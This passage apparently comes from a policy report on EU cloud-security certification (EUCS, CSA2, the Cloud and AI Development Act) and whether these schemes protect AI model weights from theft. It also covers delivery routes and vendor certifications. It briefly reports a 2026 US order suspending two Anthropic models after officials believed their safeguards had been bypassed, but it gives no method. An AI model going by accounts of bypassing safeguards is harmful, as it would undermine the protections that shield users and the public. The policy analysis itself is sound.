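The best-known forecast of the economic damage came from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon and Google, commissioned it and had an obvious interest in a large number, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong. Any such forecast depends mostly on how many customers would have to buy services certified at the top level, which nobody could know while certification remained voluntary. The cost would be modest if only defence ministries had to buy them, but very large if governments used the NIS 2 Directive to extend the obligation to banks, hospitals and manufacturers.

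Certification costs money even without ownership rules. The *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026) from BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, lists the costs of changes to products and organisations, documentation, tools, evidence preparation and outside assessors' fees. The federation wants certification to stay strictly voluntary and worries that pressure from public institutions could make it compulsory in practice.

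Each side was right about a different risk. Supporters argued that strong technical controls can't stop a provider from obeying its own government, and opponents argued that European ownership can't make up for weak controls. ENISA combined technical controls and ownership in one level, which made it hard for a buyer to see which risk a certificate addressed.

### The 2024 retreat

ENISA removed Annex J in its draft of March 2024, after governments had intervened. It merged CS-EL3 and CS-EL4 back into a single high level, which an American company could reach. Providers still had to disclose locations and jurisdiction. The draft also kept the rule that contracts must be under the law of a member state, but that rule only determines where a customer and a provider settle their disputes. It doesn't stop a foreign court from issuing orders to the provider.

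This should have made agreement easier, and the national authorities were due to consider approving the scheme on 18 June 2024. The item was dropped from the agenda the weekend before. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission had not yet explained whether a member state could add sovereignty criteria of its own. The question was urgent because national schemes normally lapse when an EU scheme takes effect. Without the right to add criteria, a government that had failed to get sovereignty requirements into the EU scheme could also lose those in its national scheme.

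EUCS has been stuck since then. Eckhardt and Hoffmann wrote in April 2025 that ENISA had still not published a final draft. They said officials had discussed bringing the strict criteria back, but that this seemed unlikely to happen.

### Would EUCS protect model weights?

#### The training environment

EUCS is a service-level scheme in every draft. A developer that wanted a certificate for its chat assistant would have to disclose every location where the assistant stores or processes customers' data. This disclosure wouldn't cover a training cluster that never receives customers' data. The developer could apply for a high-level certificate and leave the cluster out, as it could under C5.

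The cluster is in scope if it is the service being sold. A cloud company that rents out AI chips could have that service certified, including the data centre and the staff who run it. The AI developer renting the chips would benefit from the certificate, but the assessment would not cover its own researchers or their accounts. EUCS therefore fails the first test for a developer that sells an assistant, and passes it only in part for one that trains on certified machines.

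#### Weights as an asset

The Cybersecurity Act is more promising than C5 for protecting a provider's own model weights, because its objectives refer to stored, transmitted and processed data in general, whereas C5 covers only customers' information. Weights in a server's memory are data, so ENISA could have required providers to protect their own weights without a change in the law. However, the requirements on location and staff access in the draft schemes concern customers' data.

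Annex J came closest to treating model weights as needing protection, but only when they belonged to a customer. ENISA reserved CS-EL4 for data whose exposure could harm, among other things, "the protection of intellectual property". The weights of a customer's unreleased model on a rented cluster fit this description.

The annex also contained some of the strictest access rules in any of the schemes. If an outside company maintained parts of the cloud service, the provider had to vet it in advance or have a certified employee in the EU watch its work, ready to intervene in real time and cut off access. The provider also had to log, check and archive all maintenance. Supervising people who can reach sensitive data is one of the better defences against insiders, and it resembles the two-person approval that protects weights in RAND's scheme. These rules were removed with the rest of the annex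 in 2024, although they would have been useful regardless of a provider's location or ownership.

Even in 2023, the drafts offered only limited protection for model weights. The rule on staff depended on their location, so an engineer working in the EU could have accessed a customer's data unsupervised. The rule covered the cloud company and its suppliers, but not the AI developer's own researchers. As far as Eckhardt and Hoffmann's detailed account shows, the drafts also did not cap the traffic leaving the machines that hold a model.

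#### The attacker

EUCS does best on the third test. In ENISA's first draft, as Eckhardt and Hoffmann describe it, the high level was meant to protect against very capable, well-funded attackers who use the latest methods. ENISA doesn't name states, but the description fits an intelligence service much better than an ordinary criminal. The required simulated attacks also give better evidence than a questionnaire or document review.

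That still falls some way short of RAND's SL4, under which testers also try to smuggle out the weights. Testers for an EUCS certificate would attack the certified service and look for ways to reach customers' data. They could find a serious flaw that also exposed weights on the same server, but they would have no reason to try to copy a model from a research cluster. A developer could also choose the basic level, where the examiner may only have to read documents.

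The sovereignty requirements add very little to this test. They were meant to stop foreign governments from using the law to get data from a provider, but a state that uses hackers doesn't need a court order and can target a provider wherever it is headquartered. An American developer's weights are also under American jurisdiction from the day it trains them. If a European developer trains on an American cloud, a CLOUD Act order could in theory cover the weights, since they are customer data, but it is hard to imagine a criminal investigation that would need a complete copy of a model.

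### The 2026 revision

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act with a new regulation, usually called CSA2. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives four problems as reasons for the change, including the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework. The EU did not adopt its first scheme until 2024. That scheme certifies products under an international testing standard called the Common Criteria.

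CSA2 would take sovereignty out of certification. Schemes would address only technical risks and would stay voluntary unless EU or national law required them, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). ENISA would normally have one year to draft a scheme after a request, and would be responsible for updating it. The proposal would also allow certificates for the "cyber posture" of whole organisations.

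The European Commission expects work on EUCS to resume on this basis and to reach a "successful conclusion". A supply-chain security mechanism in CSA2 and the Cloud and AI Development Act would cover risks from a provider's ownership or home country. An American cloud company could then earn a high-level certificate for its technical controls, but whether a ministry could use its services for sensitive work would depend on another law.

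This division is sensible because a buyer could judge the two risks separately, but the Commission hasn't kept to it completely. The same proposal would bar certification bodies from certifying 5G products or services from suppliers that the EU considers high-risk, however well the products performed in tests, so politics would still decide who could get a certificate in that sector.

#### Progress in the Council and Parliament

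Member states generally like the certification part of CSA2. They welcomed its voluntary nature but wanted a larger role in making schemes and questioned some of the deadlines, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* of 22 May 2026. Twenty governments had sent written comments on certification by then. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of the year, planned to present a compromise text on certification in early June, and Ireland was to continue the work from July.

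Most of the argument has been about supply chains. The Commission wanted the power to designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that suppliers controlled by those countries could then lose access to public contracts, and operators of critical services might have to remove those suppliers' equipment. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen the right legal basis for the regulation. The supplier mechanism was still the most controversial part of the text when telecoms ministers debated it on 9 June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

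By the end of November the governments had reportedly given up on designating countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei could still face restrictions. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), citing Politico, reported that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing and now want the EU to assess individual companies.

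Parliament's industry committee is responsible for CSA2, and the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová leads the work. She told Tar (2026), in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*, that stronger certification is among her priorities. Parliament has been stricter than the Commission on Chinese suppliers. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that Parliament had cut the time for removing their equipment to two years. The Commission had proposed three years, and Spain wanted four.

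The Commission could in principle adopt EUCS under the 2019 Act, but it has tied the scheme's revival to CSA2, which isn't law yet. ENISA spent the summer of 2026 on another scheme, for companies that manage their customers' security, and consulted on a draft until 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union Agency for Cybersecurity opened consultation on draft cybersecurity certification scheme* (2026). Parliament and the Council must first agree on CSA2. ENISA then has to finish the EUCS draft, member states have to vote on it, and certification bodies have to prepare. A cloud provider is therefore unlikely to hold an EUCS certificate before 2028.

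The change in the Council makes little difference to the dispute over American clouds. Most people assumed the power to designate countries was aimed at China, and few expected the EU to use it against the United States. Whether an American company may handle a European government's most sensitive data now depends mainly on the Cloud and AI Development Act. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, already consider the Act discriminatory.

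## Sovereignty requirements in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would deal separately with the questions of ownership and foreign control that had blocked EUCS. The Act would determine which cloud services public bodies in the EU may buy, depending on where a provider operates and who controls it.

Other parts of the Act would speed up data centre construction, support AI research and let governments buy computing together. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2026), the Commission wants to address Europe's shortage of data centres and its reliance on a small number of cloud providers from outside the EU. The Commission reports in its proposal that EU providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there.

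The Act would not require a developer to protect its model weights from theft, though it might determine which country a copy of the weights has to be in. Auditors would also ask where an AI model was built and tested, which most cloud schemes don't cover, to find out whether a foreign company trains its AI on government data.

### The four Union assurance levels

The Act would sort cloud services into four Union assurance levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the criteria for each level. A service at a higher level would also have to meet the criteria of the levels below it.

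| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Infrastructure and assets | In the EU unless the buyer asks otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Staff | No general condition | In the EU; EU citizens available if the buyer needs them | EU citizens in the EU | As level 3 |
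| Control from outside the EU | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Only from approved countries | Not allowed |
| Foreign software | No general condition | Code audits and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | EUCS certificate, "substantial" | EUCS certificate, "substantial" | EUCS certificate, "high" |
| Who checks first | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

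An American cloud company can reach level 1 through a European subsidiary. Engineers outside the EU may still help support the service if the subsidiary can trace and govern their work. Foreign-controlled providers must also guarantee that no law in their home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. A government that learns of a flaw early can exploit it. China has had such a duty since 2021, so the rule would probably keep Chinese-controlled providers out of even the lowest level, although the Commission does not name China.

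Level 2 is much stricter for foreign-controlled providers. A provider must show that its owner cannot hamper the service, that no foreign state or company can access customers' data or interrupt the service, and that it won't have to apply foreign sanctions that EU and national law do not recognise. Auditors should look for evidence that the provider is "legally, technically and operationally" unable to comply with a foreign request for data. A wholly owned American subsidiary would find this hard to prove, because its parent appoints its managers and usually writes its software. Joint ventures that run American software under European ownership would find it easier.

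Level 3 normally excludes providers controlled from outside the EU. Control means decisive influence, and auditors have to look for it beyond majority shareholdings. They should trace every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and examine vetoes, loans and long supply contracts. A European AI company that relied on one American cloud provider for both investment and computing could therefore fail the test even if it had no majority shareholder.

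Level 4 extends the same idea to software. No foreign state or company may hold effective control over the design, maintenance or future development of the components in the service. Very few cloud services could meet this criterion today. However, the criteria do not cover the origin of hardware, so a level 4 service could run on American AI chips as long as the chips were in the EU. This concession is sensible because the leading chips have no European substitute, but it leaves a large dependence on foreign hardware.

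### How a service gets its level

For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement that it meets the criteria. It sends the statement and the evidence to the authority in the member state where it has its main establishment, and that authority decides whether to recognise the service. Statements from small and medium-sized companies take effect across the EU without this check, so a small provider could sell to a ministry in another country before any official had looked at its evidence.

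Providers that want a higher level hire an auditor, who gives a positive or negative opinion. Under the proposal, the auditor may not sell the provider other services related to the audit in the year before or the year after it, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor also may not have audited the same provider under the Act in the previous ten years, although the same firm may carry out the yearly reviews that follow an audit. These independence rules are stricter than those for IRAP assessors or C5 auditors, but the provider still chooses and pays the auditor.

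The national authority then examines the audit report and all the evidence behind it. It has 60 days to reach a draft decision, and the other member states have another 60 days to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the Commission decides. Once an authority recognises a service, the service appears in a public register and its level is valid throughout the EU.

Recognition is therefore closer to certification than to Germany's attestations. BSI does not check C5 reports, but under the Act a public authority would read the evidence before a buyer could rely on it, and other governments could challenge the authority's conclusion. This scrutiny should catch some careless or lenient audits. However, it applies only to the Act's criteria, so an official would have no ground for refusing recognition over concerns about a developer's training cluster.

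#### The missing certificate

From level 2 upwards, a provider needs an EUCS certificate, which does not yet exist. Until it does, national certification schemes take its place. Where a country has no such scheme, the provider must show that it meets the highest cybersecurity standards under EU law. The European Commission gives auditors three examples of acceptable evidence: a certificate based on the European technical specification CEN/TS 18026, a certificate from a national authority, or, if there is no national scheme, proof that the provider follows the highest standards on the market.

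French providers could use SecNumCloud here. The position of German providers is less certain because C5 results in an attestation, not a certificate. A C5 report would probably have to count as proof of high market standards, and a report based on the 2026 edition would be good evidence because that edition overlaps with EUCS. Two services at level 2 could therefore have undergone quite different technical examinations.

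### Which level a public body would need

Member states would have one year from the Act's entry into force to assess the risks of their public sector's cloud use, and would repeat the assessment at least every two years. They would identify activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice, border control, energy and health. They would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the data, the risk of a foreign state accessing it and the damage if the service stops. All other activities would need level 1.

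Member states remain responsible for the assessment, as Agence Europe reported when the Commission presented the Act. However, the Commission could set a different level if it found a country's choice inappropriate. A public body that had to change provider would get at most 12 months to move.

Buyers could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, if no recognised service met their needs and no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bidders, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could become important for AI. If the best models were available only on services without the required level, a ministry could argue that it had no reasonable alternative. An official would then have to decide how much worse a European model must be before it no longer counts as one.

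#### The Commission's estimate

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the Act, estimates that 70% of public-sector use cases would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. In its hypothetical example, a public water company could use level 1 services for its payroll, billing and helpdesk systems, but would need a higher level for the systems that monitor the water and warn of emergencies.

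These percentages rest on little evidence. The European Commission held discussions with three public authorities that represent about 200 contracting bodies, out of an estimated 6,400 public entities in the most critical sectors. It based the 20% for level 2 on assumptions behind SecNumCloud, namely that 10% of use cases need something stronger and that SecNumCloud suits a fifth to a quarter of the rest. Those assumptions give a range of 18% to 22.5%.

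The estimate also counts use cases, not computing work or money. A payroll system and an AI assistant that every civil servant uses all day each count as one use case. The figures therefore don't show how much business providers would lose or what share of government AI would end up at each level.

### The exception for approved countries

Article 18 would let the Commission approve third countries whose companies could compete at level 3. (The annexes cite Article 19 by mistake.) To be approved, a country would need an adequacy decision, the EU's finding that it protects personal data well enough. Its laws must not allow access to other data in ways that conflict with EU rules. They also must not force a provider to interrupt its service or apply sanctions that the EU does not recognise. The country must not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, and it must keep its market open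 to European cloud services and give them equivalent access to public contracts.

Approval would only allow a provider to apply. The provider would still have to go through an audit and prove that its owners could not access customers' data or disrupt the service, as at level 2.

Britain, Japan and Switzerland are plausible candidates for the exception. All three have adequacy decisions, and the Commission discussed its plans with their governments before publishing them. The United States also has an adequacy decision, but it covers only companies that join a data protection programme, and the Commission would have to consider that limit. The CLOUD Act would be another obstacle. The exception is likely to help America's allies more than the American companies that dominate the market.

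### France's SecNumCloud and Germany's C3A

France and Germany have each developed a national scheme to address the same problem. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, runs SecNumCloud, a qualification that covers both technical security and ownership. Its 2022 edition requires providers to have their headquarters in the EU and limits non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% together.

BSI covers security in C5 and independence in C3A, a separate, non-binding framework. A German buyer can ask for a C5 report, consult C3A and decide how much independence a particular task needs. This takes more work than checking for a French qualification, but it lets the buyer see whether a service falls short on security or on independence.

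The Commission's design draws on both approaches. It separates sovereignty requirements from the cybersecurity certificate, as Germany does, but still requires a certificate for sovereignty levels 2 to 4. An American service could hold the highest-level EUCS certificate and still be at sovereignty level 1.

Officials call SecNumCloud the closest existing scheme to the Act and place it roughly at level 2, because they expect the same types of provider to reach both. The match is loose because level 2 has no cap on foreign shareholdings. A wholly American-owned provider could in principle reach level 2 with enough safeguards, but could never obtain SecNumCloud. A French ministry that now insists on SecNumCloud might need to choose level 3 to keep an equally firm rule on ownership. It is also unclear where joint ventures between European and foreign companies belong. The annexes note, beside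 the evidence for level 3 software, that they "can qualify for this level", but the impact assessment discusses them under level 2.

The choice between the French and German approaches matters little for model weights, because both concern a customer's data and the independence of the service it uses. A rule about shareholders would not stop someone with a stolen password from copying the weights.

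### Would the levels protect model weights?

#### The model and the service around it

Article 16 applies the levels to cloud services that providers offer to public bodies. Public bodies do not buy the clusters that developers train their models on, so those clusters would not have to meet any level.

The levels may not cover all of an AI assistant. Officials write in the impact assessment that AI systems are products and "not concerned by the measure", because the EU's AI Act already applies to them. They define "cloud and AI computing services" as computing power for running AI systems, and do not mention training. The impact assessment is not part of the law, and the articles on the levels do not exclude AI systems. But the rules on awarding contracts list cloud services and AI systems separately, which supports the officials' reading. An auditor who followed that reading would examine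 the servers and software that deliver an assistant, and might treat the model as something the customer runs on them.

An AI assistant used over the internet is also a cloud service in the ordinary sense. A national authority could reasonably decide that the service includes the model, in which case it would matter how the weights are classified.

#### Software or assets?

The Act takes its definition of software from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. That law defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. The program that runs a model clearly fits this definition. A file of weights probably does not, because it contains numbers that the program reads, much as a photo viewer reads a photograph. Unlike a photograph, though, weights largely determine what the program does, and a court might consider that more important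 than their form.

The term "assets" fits model weights better. The European Commission defines assets as hardware and software, but its examples include "cryptographic materials" that make the service possible. Encryption keys, like weights, are numbers rather than code. If keys count as assets, weights should too, since an AI assistant cannot answer a question without them.

Classifying weights as assets or software would give them little protection. If they are assets, the copy that serves a public body at level 2 or above must be in the EU, and the provider must include it in a list of assets. The original can stay on a cluster in the United States, because that cluster is not involved in providing the service. If weights are also software, the consequences are larger but still concern control. A provider using an American model at level 2 or 3 would need a plan for replacing it. At level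 4, the provider could not use the model, because the American developer would control the model's design and future development.

The location rule could even make theft slightly easier. A developer that would otherwise serve European governments from its existing data centres would have to place another copy of its weights in the EU, and a thief needs only one copy. A well-run European data centre may be safer than an American one, but the Act would require the move regardless of which is better defended.

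When deciding whether to examine an asset, auditors should consider whether it handles customers' data, whether someone could use it to reach that data, and whether the service would stop if an attacker compromised it. A thief who copies the model weights and leaves the original in place may neither reach customers' data nor stop the service. Providers also have to report changes that could affect their recognition, but a theft that left the service running and customers' data untouched might not count as such a change.

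#### Model cards and build locations

The most promising wording for protecting model weights is in the list of evidence for auditors. At levels 2 to 4, no foreign company may use data from the service to train or fine-tune its AI. To check this, auditors should ask for model cards, short documents that describe a model, its version and the sources of its training data. They should also ask for records showing that the "build, test and release locations are in the EU", and for diagrams of every point where AI development involves customers' data.

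An auditor who followed this list would have to learn something about the training environment. Of the schemes covered so far, only Germany's AIC4 directs an examiner to that environment as clearly. For example, if a developer fine-tuned its assistant on a ministry's documents, the auditor could trace those documents into the training cluster and see which subcontractors had access to them.

However, this evidence shows little about how well a developer protects its model weights. A model card normally contains nothing about who can copy the model. A record that a developer built a model in Paris shows where the work was done, but not how many employees can download the weights or how fast data can leave the building. A developer could supply all of these documents and still keep its weights on a poorly protected server.

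Read literally, the request about locations would also exclude every model built in the United States, even at level 2, which is open to American-controlled providers. The Commission probably did not intend this, because the list of evidence is only indicative and the underlying criterion prohibits foreign companies from training on customers' data but does not prohibit models they have already trained. It is more natural to read the request as covering records of AI development that uses data from the service. The location of the training cluster would then not matter for a model that was fully trained in California and is not trained further on data from its European users.

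#### A customer's own weights

Weights can count as customer data under the Act, but for fewer customers than under C5 or the UK principles, because the list of evidence defines a customer as a public body with a contract for the service. If a health ministry fine-tuned a model on a level 3 service, the resulting weights would be data that the ministry had produced by using the service. The provider would have to keep them in the EU and out of reach of foreign states and companies.

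An AI developer that rents a cluster is not a public body, so its weights do not fit this definition, even if they are on the same machines as a public body's data. The provider may well protect all its customers in the same way, and its EUCS certificate would cover private customers too. But the Act's rules on data would not entitle the developer to that protection, even though its weights are probably more valuable than a public body's.

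#### Models with public support

The Act also has a part on developing AI, under which the EU would support projects that build leading models as "strategic assets", including models for cybersecurity. A project could receive publicly owned computing time if it was pioneering, involved at least three member states and used computing resources that those states had pooled. The article that sets these conditions does not require the project to protect its model weights. This omission is more surprising because the governments involved would have paid for much of the training and could easily have made protection a condition.

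Research funding might help in the longer term. The Commission's list of research challenges includes making data centres more resistant to targeted attacks and stopping people from extracting commercial secrets from trained models. These aims are useful, but no one would have to use the results.

The Commission could strengthen the levels without a new law, because it could amend the criteria and the list of evidence, both of which it would have to review at least every 18 months. The introduction to the Act lists espionage and "technology leakage" among the dangers of depending on foreign providers, which gives some basis for a criterion on model weights. Such a criterion would still apply only to services for public bodies, and opponents could argue that theft from a private training cluster has little to do with the public order that the Act is meant to protect.

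### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A foreign government can quickly interrupt an AI service, as the US government showed nine days after the Commission published its proposal. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, which LBC (2026) reproduced. A company that serves people over the internet cannot quickly check every user's nationality, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

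The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026), but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said the order contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way around the models' safeguards (Reuters, *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

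Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. DW describes the group as American cybersecurity firms. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model or to give foreign nationals in the United States access to them. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A later Fortune article (2026) quoted Lutnick as writing that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US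 interests.

#### Evidence of dependence

For European governments, this was better evidence of dependence than the CLOUD Act, a legal power with few known uses against them. A foreign government cut off customers across Europe within a day, then restored their access on terms it had negotiated with the provider without their involvement. EU policymakers reacted swiftly to the order, according to Bracy, editorial director of the privacy association IAPP.

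Still, the interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected two models, and the order did not single out Europe. It would have inconvenienced a ministry that could switch to another model, but caused serious trouble for one that had built a critical system around Fable 5.

Level 1 would not have prevented the June 2026 incident. An American provider can have a European subsidiary, keep all its data in Frankfurt and still obey a US government order, because level 1 does not require it to guarantee continued service. Level 2 does, but after June 2026 an auditor should find it difficult to accept that guarantee from a company that the US government can order to withdraw its model. The incident would also count against the United States if it sought approval for level 3, since an approved country may not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

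But if AI systems fall outside the levels, as the impact assessment suggests, the Act would leave much of this dependence in place. A ministry could rent level 3 computing from a European company, run an American model on it and suddenly lose the right to use that model. The European company might be able to keep the machines running, but whether it could lawfully keep running the model would depend on its licence and the wording of the order.

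#### No evidence about theft

The suspension is almost no evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights. The reported concern was that people could misuse the model through its normal interface by persuading it to ignore its safeguards. Nobody reported that a foreign state had copied the weights, and closing the interface did not remove them from Anthropic's servers.

The part of the order about employees is more relevant to protecting model weights, because export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to technology as an export. Giving fewer people access leaves fewer accounts for a thief to steal, but nationality is a crude way to choose those people. The order would have excluded a trusted foreign engineer without restricting an American colleague who had unlimited download rights. The EU citizenship rule at level 3 has the same weakness, and it applies only to staff who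 deliver or run the service, which leaves out most researchers.

### Supporters, opponents and the timetable

Both Parliament and the Council had asked for a law of this kind before the Commission proposed one. In a 2025 report on technological sovereignty, members of Parliament called for an act that would strengthen European cloud providers and define a sovereign cloud. In December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in highly critical uses, to deal with the reach of foreign laws. That request was narrower than the Commission's proposal, which sets a minimum level for the whole public sector. Governments that resisted ownership rules in EUCS may find them easier to accept here, because they would choose which activities need level 3 or 4. But they could object to the Commission's power to overrule them.

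Several EU stakeholders support the Act, while its critics worry about market access, according to European Parliament Research. In the consultation before the proposal, 77% of public authorities supported a purchasing criterion on sovereignty and resilience, compared with 53% of all respondents. Many European companies wanted a common definition. Non-EU companies and business associations argued that the location of a provider's headquarters should not be enough to exclude it.

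The Commission partly accommodated the American providers. They could compete for level 1 contracts with little difficulty and for level 2 contracts with considerable effort. The Commission estimates that this would leave 90% of public-sector use cases open to them. The charge of discrimination is strongest at levels 3 and 4, which would normally be closed to American companies. The Commission replies that international rules on public procurement allow restrictions necessary to protect public order. The June suspension supports that defence, but a restriction on a hospital's archive would be harder to justify than one on a military system.

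American providers could also lose private customers. Companies in critical sectors could carry out the same risk assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could make them compulsory in some circumstances. Eurosmart (2026), a European digital security industry association, proposes going further by requiring organisations in highly critical sectors, which would include many banks and energy companies, to assess sovereignty risks and use level 3 or 4 services. Its members could gain business from such a rule, but it reasonably argues that a power cut is just as harmful when a private company runs the grid.

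European Parliament Research still listed the Act as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Parliament and the Council have agreed to aim for a deal by the end of 2027. The Commission allows another year for the measures to take effect, so it expects the Act to apply from early 2029. The first national risk assessments would be due a year later. Until then, European public bodies that want protection from foreign control will have to rely on national schemes and the terms of their contracts.

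## How the delivery route decides whose copy of the weights is examined

A government department can often choose how to get a particular AI model. The developer may sell it directly, a large cloud company or a local operator may offer it, or the department may be able to run it on its own machines. With each route, a different organisation holds the copy of the weights that the department uses. An assessor examines whoever runs the service, which isn't always the company that made the model.

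Suppose an American developer trains a closed-weight model, meaning one whose weights it doesn't publish. The training cluster, research copies and backups are all in the United States. A department in another country wants to use the model.

| Delivery route | Who holds the copy that serves the department | Whose system an assessor examines | Copies outside the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, often on rented machines | The developer's, for that service | Training, research and backup copies; copies that serve other versions of the product |
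| A large cloud platform | The cloud company | The cloud company's | All the developer's copies; the platform's copies in regions outside the report |
| A sovereign operator | The operator, if the model runs locally | The operator's | All copies held by the developer and the operator's technology partner |
| The government's own machines | The department | The department's | All the developer's copies |

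The training cluster is in the last column for every route the department can take. The routes differ in how much a buyer learns about the developer and how many new copies of the weights they create.

### The developer's own service

When a developer sells directly to a department, staff log in to a service the developer runs. The developer controls the copy of the weights but may not own the machine that holds it. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, for instance, states that the infrastructure serving its products runs on cloud providers. An assessor can examine the developer's service and rely on a separate report for the data centre, as C5 auditors may do with subcontractors.

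This is the only route where an assessor normally examines the developer itself. That gives the weights some protection even if the training cluster is out of scope, because a company tends to use the same login system throughout. If an assessor finds a weakness in how engineers log in to the chat service, the research division probably has it too.

The examination is less valuable if the developer builds a separate version of its product for governments. OpenAI does this for American agencies with ChatGPT FedRAMP, which it owns and operates with tighter access restrictions than the ordinary business version. The restrictions help protect the copies of the weights used for that service, but if the same model is also available to ordinary customers, a thief can target the copies that serve them instead.

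#### What OpenAI and Anthropic list

A buyer on this route would look for certificates in the developer's own name. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is organised by product. Anthropic's list is shorter and covers its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, the interface through which other software uses its models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API; two products for American government | Commercial products, including Claude for Work and the API |
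| Reports and certificates for business products | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701 (some products lack one of these) | SOC 2 Types I and II, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 |
| Government schemes | FedRAMP Low and Moderate; TX-RAMP Level 2, a Texas scheme | None listed |
| Cyber Essentials, IRAP, C5 or AIC4 | None listed | None listed |
| Legal entity | Not named | Not named |
| Date | 28 July 2026 | Undated |

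SOC 2 is an American attestation similar in form to C5. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, and its ISO 27001 certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Anthropic also lists a configuration suitable for American health data and directs customers to its trust portal for copies of its documents.

ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly, has the widest scope. According to OpenAI's security page, the company's ISO 42001 management system covers consumer and business "products and models", with OpenAI as both producer and provider. An examiner working to that standard has a reason to ask how OpenAI develops models. But the standard deals with how an organisation governs its AI, and a certificate isn't evidence that anyone tested whether a file could be copied from the training cluster.

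The missing legal entity matters most to a British buyer, because a Cyber Essentials certificate applies to a particular company. The buyer would have to ask which company will sign the contract and whether that company holds a certificate.

### A large cloud platform

Many governments already have cloud accounts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and can add an AI model to them. Amazon's AI platform, Bedrock, offers models from several developers. Amazon's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon deploys the models within its own cloud, in a separate account for each developer, and that the developers can't access these accounts. Amazon therefore has its own copy of the weights.

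AWS is also the company that assessors examine. Its list of services assessed under IRAP at PROTECTED (updated 2 July 2026) and its list for C5 (updated 13 January 2026) both include Bedrock but exclude Bedrock Marketplace, an additional catalogue of models. An assessor may therefore have examined the service that delivers one model on the platform but not the service that delivers another. AWS doesn't forbid customers to use services missing from its IRAP list, and leaves them to decide what the missing assessment means for their data.

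#### Shared responsibility and inherited controls

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers, which they call shared responsibility. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, the infrastructure that AWS protects, from security "in" the cloud, which the customer handles. The customer decides who may use an assistant, which documents the assistant can read and how long to keep the conversations.

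An assessor has already examined AWS's part, so the customer can rely on AWS's controls, which security staff call "inheriting" them. A department that builds an assistant on Bedrock doesn't have to check the data centre's locks or the disposal of old disks, because the platform's report covers them. It only has to arrange an assessment of what it has added.

A company that sells software built on a cloud platform is in the same position. Vikash, an IRAP assessor, warns such companies that the platform's assessment covers only the platform's infrastructure layer. Their application, settings, user accounts and data handling need a separate assessment. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, completed one at PROTECTED in November 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Harvey wins IRAP assessment for Australian government*). Vikash adds that a narrow assessment boundary keeps the number of controls and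 the cost manageable for small suppliers. This is sensible advice, but it gives them little reason to include anything the service can do without.

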